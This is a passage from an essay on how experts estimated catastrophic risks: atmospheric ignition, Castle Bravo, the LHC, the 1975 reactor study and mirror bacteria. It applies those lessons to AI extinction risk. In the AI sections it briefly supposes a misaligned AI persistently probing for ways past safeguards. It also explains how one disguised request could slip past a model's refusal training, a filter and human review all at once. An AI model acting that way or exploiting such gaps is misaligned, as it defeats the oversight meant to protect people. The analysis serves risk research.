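They had two further reasons for confidence. First, a bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature to start the reaction. Heating the nuclei alone would take the energy from splitting over a tonne of uranium, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split less than a kilogram. Second, radiation escaping from a large ball of hot air would hit electrons and carry off more of their energy, so the losses would increase as the reaction spread.

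The authors concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They left open a "distant" probability that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously across the world.

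The safety factor was only 1.6, which looks alarmingly small when life on Earth is at stake, because the calculation used deliberately pessimistic values for the unknowns. A realistic fusion rate would have given a much larger factor. This pessimism makes the calculation persuasive, since a sceptic could overturn it only by finding something it had left out altogether.

### Did Compton accept odds of three in a million?

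People often say that the physicists went ahead after putting the chance of ignition at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than about three in a million, and the calculation put it slightly lower.

This is probably not a real estimate. LA-602 contains no probability, only the ratio of losses to gains, and nobody can turn a ratio of 1.6 into odds without guessing how likely the calculation was to be wrong. Bethe later rejected the story and said ignition had never been a matter of odds. If the number means anything, it may be the most risk Compton was willing to accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk would have meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

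### Castle Bravo

Nuclear physicists could still be badly wrong about their own bombs. In March 1954 Los Alamos tested Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb that spread fallout over islanders and a fishing crew. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost twice the top of the wider range.

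The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly thought lithium-7 would do nothing useful, but fast neutrons can make tritium from it as well, so the bomb had more fuel than they expected. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use this account as a dramatic example of experts who understood the theory but built too narrow a model.

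The lithium-7 explanation is false, according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024). It was plausible because in March 1954 a Los Alamos physicist published a first estimate of how readily fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7, covering only part of the process, and by July a colleague had raised the figure more than sixfold. But when Los Alamos simulated the test with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and Peter Rambo of Lawrence Livermore got similar results with his own laboratory's codes. The article doesn't give the details of these simulations, so outsiders can't easily check them, although two laboratories agreeing is fairly good evidence. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the error lay elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and they think the real reason may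 never be fully understood.

The correction makes Bravo a more troubling example. A longer checklist might keep specialists from forgetting a reaction. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, specialists working from well-tested physics underestimated the yield by a factor of about 2.5, and 70 years later their successors still can't say which part of the calculation was wrong.

That error is larger than the safety factor of 1.6 in LA-602, but the two numbers are not comparable, because the Bravo forecast was a best guess, which could be too high or too low, while the ignition calculation deliberately assumed the worst case. Bravo weakens one reassurance from 1946, that a dangerous bomb would have to be far bigger than any then planned. It released as much energy as splitting roughly 800 kilograms of uranium, though it did not come close to heating 1,000 cubic metres of air to 100 billion degrees.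 Bravo does not affect the argument about radiation losses, which did not depend on the size of bombs.

### The collider and the cosmic rays

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) accelerates protons to almost the speed of light and smashes them together. Each collision has only about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes, but concentrated in a space far smaller than an atom. Critics feared that the LHC might create something that would grow and destroy the planet. An earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), had raised much the same fears. Its laboratory had to address them before the machine started running, and *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found no reason to delay it.

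CERN commissioned its own review from five physicists, four of them on its staff. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, considered four hypothetical products:

- a microscopic black hole that swallows the matter around it;
- a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing strange quarks, which might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself;
- a bubble of a different kind of vacuum, which would expand and destroy everything it reached;
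- a magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole, which might break up protons.

Their main argument was that nature has already done the experiment. Cosmic rays are particles from space that hit the Earth at enormous speeds. One with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts strikes the atmosphere with as much effective energy as an LHC collision. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them arrive per square centimetre per second, the Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and the planet is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old:

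5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² collisions

Ellis and colleagues expected each of the LHC's two largest detectors to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have already caused the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. The Sun's surface is 10,000 times larger than the Earth's, so the equivalent there is about a billion programmes. Stars still exist even though those in the visible universe have together undergone the equivalent of around 10³¹ programmes.

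The review acknowledged a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may fly through the Earth. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so some of what they create might be slow enough to stay. A black hole with an electric charge would slow down inside the Earth in either case, but a neutral one made by a cosmic ray might escape.

To close the gap, Ellis and colleagues studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, these stars would have been destroyed long ago, in explosions that astronomers would have noticed. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, a black hole would do less damage to such stars, but it would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years.

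The review also explained that, in theory, tiny black holes should vanish almost immediately by giving off Hawking radiation. No experiment had detected that radiation, but the argument from dense stars doesn't depend on it. The review's case against strangelets relied partly on data from RHIC. The collisions that might produce strangelets are so hot that one forming there would be like an ice cube forming in a furnace. The reviewers planned to check this against the LHC's own early data.

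### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ellis and colleagues did not give a probability of disaster. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), an article on how courts should treat such experiments. One objection to such a small number is that the physicists are much more likely than that to have made a mistake.

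Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put this objection into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with A true or with A false, so its total probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

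P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report can supply only P(X|A), because its authors assume that their own argument is sound. The other terms express model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or theory behind an estimate is itself wrong.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument fails, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

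P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though they know that lives depend on it. One influential argument for RHIC's safety took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. That is over a million times greater than the yearly risk of two in a billion that the argument produced.

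Physicists had overlooked a flaw in the safety case for RHIC. They took the Earth's survival under cosmic rays as evidence that collisions are harmless. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, however dangerous collisions were. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, just as Frisch and Peierls got the critical mass badly wrong but were right that a bomb was possible.

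So the result depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. That number is a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. Changing it can greatly change the total, even if the other two numbers from the example stay the same.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
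| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Someone who already thinks the feared event is wildly implausible can choose the last row, where the formula changes nothing. The formula shows that a tiny published probability should not reassure us by itself, but it can't provide a better estimate.

Ord and colleagues reply that anyone who picks a very low figure must justify it. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008 and a one in 10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further work, and concluded that the 2008 safety case should not be treated as final. That seems too demanding for the LHC, because an error in one argument would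 not invalidate the others, and they themselves say that independent arguments reduce the chance of error. Even if black holes failed to evaporate, the dense stars would still be evidence that they are harmless.

They also considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answered that, with no plausible mechanism for this, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. A mechanism therefore matters even in their approach, because it gives a reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other.

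### What AI lacks

Physicists could check these threats for three reasons. The people who raised them specified a mechanism, so others knew what to calculate. Physicists also had a well-tested theory of how fast hot gas loses energy and how particles behave. For the collider, cosmic rays provided a natural comparison that held even if parts of the theory were wrong. LA-602 had no such comparison, which may be why it calls for more experiments.

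The path from AI to human deaths is spelled out only in part, and the route through biological weapons is much better specified than loss of control. Engineers have no settled theory for predicting what a future system will be able to do or what aims it will have after training. They also have no natural comparison, because nobody has seen what happens to a species that builds machines cleverer than itself. The human record of wiping out other species, which some people cited to Andrew Ng, is only a loose analogy.

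The method of LA-602 is also hard to apply to AI. LA-602 could assume the worst about nitrogen and still find that the reaction died out, because physics limits how bad the worst can be. Nobody knows a comparable limit on the abilities or aims of a future AI, so assuming the worst or the best about them would decide in advance whether the catastrophe happens.

The essay *On AI Doom* points out that Manhattan Project scientists mostly stopped worrying about ignition once they had done the calculation, and that experts never took the collider fears very seriously, whereas many AI researchers still fear extinction. This difference is a fair answer to anyone who cites the two episodes as proof that such fears always come to nothing. But the calculation justified the physicists' confidence, and surveys of AI researchers can't substitute for a similar calculation about AI.

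AI has no widely accepted safety argument to serve as A in the formula, which leaves only the chance of disaster without one, the term Ord and colleagues found hardest to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is only a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials behind them, and decision-makers often have to work with rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but the difference is large, because the *Challenger* engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and could explain how a leak would destroy the shuttle.

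Model uncertainty also counts against very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that extinction from AI is 99% likely. If we think the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 10% if it isn't, our overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 55%. That is still a terrible risk, though the 10% is a guess here too.

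## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975: estimating accidents without a record of them

Physicists could judge whether the atmosphere would ignite by comparing the energy gained with the energy lost. No single equation covers a nuclear power station, which has thousands of parts that can break and staff who can make mistakes. When the American government wanted to know in the 1970s how likely a meltdown was, engineers split the accident into small steps and estimated the probability of each. Some AI researchers now want to use the same method.

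### A danger with no accidents to count

Engineers knew how a reactor could kill people, but not how often it would happen. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so if the cooling fails, the core melts and may release radioactive material. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reported that American commercial reactors of the usual type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record proves little, because even if every reactor had a one in 200 chance of melting down each year, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no meltdown in 200 reactor-years. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have a meltdown about every two years.

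At first, regulators relied on distance. In the late 1940s, a safety committee under Edward Teller, who had raised the fear of igniting the atmosphere, proposed an empty zone around each reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The rule required a distance of five miles for a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that the rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, the remote site where the government made plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until 1975, then asked designers to guard against a list of "credible" accidents, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. Engineers judged which accidents were credible.

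Early attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor accident went badly. In 1957, a government report estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, but some experts refused to say how likely it was, because any number would imply that somebody could know. An update in 1965 found even worse consequences. To put these in context, the AEC hired a firm to estimate the odds, and the firm's estimates ranged from one in 10⁸ to one in 10¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for 700,000 times the age of the universe between major accidents. The AEC didn't trust the estimates and never published the update. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it in 1970, the agency refused but promised a new study.

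The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes his meeting in March 1972 with Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser who had doubted that probability methods were ready. Rasmussen warned that the shortage of data might make the results inaccurate, and Hanauer thought they might have to learn by trying. The study took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million.

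### Fault trees and event trees

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next, splitting at each safety system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes.

Suppose a pipe breaks and water drains from the core. Any one of three pumps can replace the water. A fault tree gives the chance that a pump fails. Say that a pump fails if its motor won't start, which happens six times in 1,000, or if its valve sticks, which happens four times in 1,000. When either fault is enough, we add the probabilities, which is almost exact for small numbers: 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.01. When several things must all go wrong, we multiply the probabilities. The event tree then has four branches.

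| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First pump works | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| First fails, second works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| First two fail, third works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| All three fail, core melts | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000001 |

If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the core melts in this way once in a billion years. Nobody could wait to observe that, but engineers can test pumps, and each pump fails about 100 times in 10,000 tests. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) explained in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the method is so attractive because the separate failures happen often enough for people to count them and learn from them, even if the accident never happens. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the panel that wrote the report, which spent a year reviewing Rasmussen's work.

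### One cause, three failures

Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in every 100 has a cause that stops all three. Perhaps the same mechanic reassembled them all wrongly, or they share a power cable and it burns. Then

P(all three fail) ≈ 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The risk is now 100 times higher. A fourth pump would hardly help, because the bad mechanic or the burnt cable would stop it too.

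Rasmussen's team knew that failures could share a cause but had little data on how often they did. For example, the team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 affects all of them, it is 10⁻⁶. The team took the square root of the product of these two numbers and got 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher, and there was no evidence to favour either method.

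A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how a shared cause could disable systems meant to back each other up. A worker's mistake set cables alight, and the fire affected more than 1,600 of them, including 628 that were important for safety. Builders had broken the rules for keeping such cables apart. At the worst point, operators had lost control of all 11 relief valves and their only source of water was a small pump intended for another job, but they repaired the valves in time.

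Rasmussen's team then calculated a one in 300 chance that the fire would have melted the core. The last four valves had failed after five and a half hours, and as part of the calculation the team treated the time of failure as random and found a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. In fact, the valves failed because the operators had used them so often that they ran out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

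### What the study estimated and what the Lewis review made of it

The final report, WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. That was higher than earlier estimates, but Rasmussen's team expected most meltdowns to do less harm than people had feared. With 100 reactors running, an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car crash. The public summary also claimed that other disasters, such as fires and dam failures, were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. This comparison counted only people who would die soon after an accident, not those who would develop cancer years later. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

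Lewis and colleagues called fault trees and event trees a sound method and wanted the regulator to use them more. They also credited the team for its work on the relative importance of different kinds of accident. Before 1975, safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the trees showed that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. In one type of reactor, the biggest contributor to core melts turned out to be a check valve problem, which the plants concerned had dealt with by 1978.

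But Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk, and did not accept the numbers as precise. The team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. It had based its figures for many components on a handful of cases, and reviewers could hardly follow the calculations. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated range of error was too narrow. An interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were, and he replied that this was exactly so.

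In an industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the contractor Science Applications, Inc. argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. It also thought the error ranges were too small by a factor of 13, so even a defender of nuclear power agreed with Lewis that the study had understated the uncertainty.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the public summary. Two months later, a reactor melted.

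### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps in the outer cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. An unauthorised maintenance procedure had kept the backup pumps from working. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve while the operators, misled by their instruments, switched off pumps that the core needed. Part of the fuel melted, though little radiation reached the public.

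Bartel gives the study some credit for anticipating this. The accident was a small leak, the kind that Rasmussen's team had warned about. But the team had not listed a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps they needed. It had also studied a different make of reactor, so its sequences cannot be compared step by step with the accident. Bartel adds that the study correctly predicted that the containment building would hold the damage. That credit seems generous, since the 1975 summary predicted that a fully molten core would eventually melt through the concrete floor, and at Three Mile Island the fuel never left its steel vessel.

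The accident is also weak evidence about the accuracy of the study's main risk estimate. If reactors of this type had run for a total of 500 years by then, an annual risk of one in 20,000 would give a 2.5% chance of a core melt. At the top of the team's range, one in 4,000, the chance would be about 12%. One partial meltdown isn't enough to determine whether the estimate was too low or the industry was unlucky.

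Human behaviour was the hardest part of an accident to model. Six months before Three Mile Island, Lewis and colleagues wrote that operators might make an accident much worse or much better, in ways that were hard to analyse. They suspected that the study gave staff too little credit, because operators at Browns Ferry had improvised and saved the reactor. At Three Mile Island, however, the operators made the accident worse. A fault tree can include the chance that someone forgets to press a button, but it can't easily include an operator who misunderstands the situation and does something that would make sense if they were right.

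### The pathways nobody listed

The method counts only the pathways that someone has thought of. If engineers list 50 ways to melt a core and there are 51, the total leaves out the probability of the 51st, and nothing in the calculation shows that it is missing. This completeness problem is one way the argument behind an estimate can be wrong, as Ord and colleagues warned in the case of the collider.

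Lewis and colleagues thought a strictly complete list of accident sequences was impossible, because a real plant has perhaps billions of them. The omissions matter only if they add much to the total risk, and the panel disagreed about whether they do. Some members reasoned that several hundred reactor-years of operation should have produced early signs of any major pathway the team had missed, and that only Browns Ferry might count as such a sign. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up so many known and unknown sequences and be confident that the risk was far below what experience alone could show.

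The panel listed eight shared causes that could disable several systems at once, including fires, earthquakes, floods and acts of violence, and recommended building defences against each. If engineers can stop a fire, they don't need to trace every sequence that could begin with one.

Robert Budnitz, who served on the panel, said 40 years later that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were more or less right. That may be fair for breakdowns inside a plant running at full power, which the study covered in detail. But the 2011 accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan started outside the plant, with an earthquake and tsunami. Emergency power survived the earthquake but failed when the tsunami arrived, and three cores melted.

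Missing pathways always make the total too low, but other omissions, such as leaving out operators' ability to improvise, can make it too high. Neither a low total nor the existence of gaps is therefore enough to prove whether something is safe or dangerous.

### Trying the method on AI

Several papers from 2025 try to apply this kind of analysis, called probabilistic risk assessment, to advanced AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that the nuclear version needs substantial changes because AI systems adapt to new situations, their inner workings are hard to understand, and the harm may spread through society instead of coming from a broken part. The paper also holds that the most dependable assurances about advanced AI would require proof, which a risk estimate does not provide.

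Adaptability is probably the most serious difference between AI and a reactor. A person misusing an AI system will keep trying until something works, and a misaligned system with enough ability might do the same, while a broken pump does not adapt to defeat the next one. That makes it risky to multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. An AI company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, add an automatic filter and have staff review suspicious conversations. If each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 100, multiplication implies that all three will miss one in a million. But a request disguised as ordinary medical research may get past all three for the same reason.

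*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to quantify the risk from a scenario such as a cyberattack. Researchers break the scenario into parameters, such as the chance that a step succeeds or the size of the ransom. They pair each parameter with an indicator of what language models can do, and experts estimate the parameter's value at different levels of that ability. Each expert first works alone to give a best guess and a range. The group then discusses the guesses, the experts revise them, and the researchers combine the results. According to the paper, the nuclear industry uses expert judgement in a similar way.

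Researchers can measure the first part of this by testing what a model does, but they have to use judgement to get from a test result to the chance of a successful attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also acknowledges that where AI adds to an existing danger, there is often little data on how large the danger was without AI. If experts agree that AI doubles the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds, but nobody knows whether that chance was one in 100 or one in 10,000, they still can't say what it is now.

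Errors also multiply along a chain. If a scenario has five steps and the experts overestimate each by a factor of two, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times too high. The errors may not cancel out, because experts who have read the same papers may all be wrong in the same direction. Asking them separately at first guards against group pressure but does not correct a shared mistake. The same caution applies to the six-premise estimate of AI takeover, which also multiplies judgements.

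Lewis and colleagues defended expert guesses in principle. Racetrack odds are only opinions, they noted, but over many races they closely match the results because the people setting them have watched thousands of races. They worried most about guesses on events nobody had experience with, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. Cybercrime is closer to the racetrack, since attacks happen every day and investigators can study them, but loss of control over an AI far more capable than people is more like the pressure vessel because nobody has experience with it.

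*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends using risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's five levels for dealing with uncertainty. At the lowest level, analysts only identify the worst case. At the highest, they draw a family of curves that show the probability of each amount of harm and their confidence in those probabilities. Misuse scenarios with many past cases may support a rough range of probabilities, but for extinction, analysts can hardly get beyond the lowest level.

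Lewis and colleagues advised engineers to draw the trees even when they have too little data, say where their knowledge ends, and not feel obliged to put numbers on what they can't quantify. The check valve was worth fixing whatever the exact chance of a meltdown. Similarly, an AI company could draw a tree of its three safeguards, see that one disguise defeats them all, and change one without first working out the probability of a disaster.

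## Mirror bacteria: a warning issued before the organism exists

Rasmussen's team could test pumps and valves because reactors already existed, but nobody had made mirror bacteria when 38 scientists warned about them in December 2024. The scientists feared that the bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants around the world. The group, which included some who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, asked other scientists never to do so.

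### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Life relies almost entirely on one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. The cell should work as well as an ordinary one, but its molecules would fit badly with those of other living things. Two of the 38 scientists, writing in Think Global Health, compare this to putting a left hand into a right-handed glove.

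Evolution could not produce such a cell from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. A laboratory might one day make one. Chemists can already make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody has reported a mirror organism that can reproduce. Nobody has even assembled an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. The two scientists in Think Global Health expect a mirror bacterium to be possible in 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars.

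### The warnings of 1992 and 2024

The idea that mirror life might be dangerous is more than 30 years old. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a 1992 warning in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". The warning seems to have had little effect. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells.

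Some people even thought mirror life would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined it as a closed system that would not affect other life. They started from the same fact as the 1992 warning, that mirror cells and ordinary life would hardly interact, but drew the opposite conclusion. Church later changed his mind and co-wrote the 2024 warning with 37 others.

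Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published that warning in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and synthetic biology. Most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. They traced a sequence of steps from the creation of a mirror bacterium to widespread death.

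| Step | What people have observed | What the authors infer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a mirror bacterium | Chemists have made some of the parts | Further progress could lead to a whole cell |
| It grows outside the laboratory | Some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness | Mirror versions could do the same |
| It gets into bodies | Ordinary bacteria regularly slip through the skin, gut and lungs | Mirror bacteria would too |
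| The immune system fails to clear it | Mirror proteins resist breakdown and do not reliably trigger antibodies | A whole mirror cell would escape many defences |
| It multiplies and kills | Nothing direct | Unchecked growth would harm the host and might kill it |
| It spreads through the environment | Invasive species with few predators can spread fast | Viruses and many other predators of bacteria could not keep it in check |

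The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes the case as built largely on existing experiments and established biology. That is fair for the first four steps, although the immune experiments used isolated molecules, not living cells. The last two steps are mostly inference.

Pathogens that kill their hosts quickly usually have less time to infect others, but this would not limit a mirror bacterium living in soil and water, because it could survive without a host. Immune systems across the animal kingdom also depend on the handedness of molecules, so the same weakness might expose many species at once.

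### Would it make anyone ill?

The most important disagreement about the mechanism is over what a mirror bacterium would do inside the body. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records the views of specialists who met with the British government's chief scientific adviser in January 2025. They agreed that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system, but pointed out that the same molecular mismatch might stop it from causing disease in the usual ways, such as by invading cells. They did not know which effect would be stronger.

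Supporters of the warning reply that a mirror bacterium would not need the usual ways of causing harm. James Smith, one of the 38 authors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that it would only have to grow. *Microbial Primer*, an introductory article from 2026, also argues that a bacterium without toxins would be extremely dangerous if nothing cleared it from the body. This is a good answer if the bacterium can find enough food in the body. Nobody has measured how fast it would grow, and the British specialists were unsure how well it would, though they thought even a little growth could be harmful.

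Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two microbiologists who were founding members of the American government's advisory board on biosecurity, give another reason for doubt in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026). Some natural bacteria have outer coats that contain mirror amino acids, and these can provoke an immune response. A vaccine based on one such coat, from the anthrax bacterium, produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the germ. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that the immune system is "not completely defenseless". However, they expect that an important part of it, which must cut proteins into pieces before it can respond, would not work, and they would not want to rely on the rest.

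Imperiale and Casadevall also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist. Biologists cannot grow an estimated 99% of microbes in the laboratory, and some of these might fail to grow because they need mirror nutrients. If so, life has been coping with mirror microbes all along. Cosmic rays reassured physicists about the collider in a similar way, but physicists had detected cosmic rays, while Imperiale and Casadevall admit that they have no evidence for mirror microbes.

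Adamala and colleagues could not rule out deadly infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", but they gave no probability. One of them, Michael Kay, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate. The technical report, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, an online magazine, warns that vulnerable plants and animals could go extinct. That falls well short of warning that every human would die. WHO expects a few existing antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, and these might save some people, although treating whole forests with them would be impossible.

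The path from mirror bacteria to catastrophe is therefore grade 3 on the four grades of clarity, though experiments support several of its steps. The path to human extinction is a weaker grade 3.

### What the scientists asked for

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating them, and funders to announce that they would not pay for it. They also wanted controls on a few key components, such as a complete mirror genome, so that anyone who tried to make the bacteria would face several slow and expensive steps.

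The recommendation covers even bacteria with built-in safeguards. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but it might evolve to survive without it, and someone else could remove the safeguard. High-security laboratories also have accidents. Drugs might protect some patients and crops, but Adamala and colleagues doubted that anyone could use them widely enough to stop the bacteria from spreading through ecosystems.

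They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules intended for research or medicine, which cannot reproduce. They also encouraged work on detecting and defending against mirror bacteria, as long as it didn't involve making one.

### The response in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a meeting in Asilomar, California, signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The two scientists writing in Think Global Health said that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

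Official bodies have since responded to the warning, and MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) list many of them in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. One is Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety, which endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. In February 2026 an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published the next month, proposed a global forum to agree on "red lines" before the technology is ready. These are only recommendations, and MacKenzie and colleagues describe international legislation as something that may come later.

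The agreement is somewhat less independent than it looks. WHO's account of the danger closely follows the article in *Science*. Two of the 12 participants in the British meeting co-wrote that article. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which James Smith directs, paid for the National Academies' workshop on mirror biology in the United States. This doesn't make the warning wrong, but several endorsements that rest on one technical report should count for less than several separate investigations.

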